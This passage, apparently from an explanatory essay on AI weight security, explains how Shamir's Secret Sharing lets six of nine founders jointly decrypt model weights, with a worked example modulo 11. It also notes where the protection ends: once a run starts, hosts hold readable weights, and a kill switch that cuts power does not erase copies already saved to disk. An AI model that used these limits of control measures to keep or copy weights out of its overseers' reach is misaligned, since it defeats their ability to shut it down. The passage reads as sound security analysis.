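A project can protect a stored model far better than a running one. Forethought's plan requires six of the nine founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, and Shamir's Secret Sharing can enforce this mathematically. To share a secret number s, such as the key to an encrypted file, the software picks five random numbers and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

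using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Founder 1 receives f(1), founder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any six of these values determine the whole polynomial and therefore s.

A smaller case shows why fewer values reveal nothing. Suppose two founders are enough to recover the secret, the arithmetic wraps around at 11, the secret s is 5, and the polynomial s + a₁x is 5 + 3x. Founder 1 gets 8, and founder 2 gets 0 because 5 + 6 = 11. From one share, founder 1 knows only that s + a₁ = 8. Since a₁ could be anything, all eleven possible secrets remain equally likely. The two founders together can subtract their shares to find a₁ = 3 and then s = 5.

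So five of the nine founders together would know no more about the key than an outsider, and their encrypted copies of the weights wouldn't save them any training. By contrast, a split model can sometimes still answer simple questions with only half of its experts. The project can also lose three shares by accident and still open the file.

The protection ends when a run starts, because six founders must then release the key so the sites can load readable weights. The project would also have to encrypt every new version of the weights it saves during training.

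If each site holds a whole copy of the model, the founders' agreement matters only until the run begins, because each host then has the readable weights in its own building. A kill switch that cut the power would clear the chips' memory, but it would not erase a copy the host had already saved to disk.
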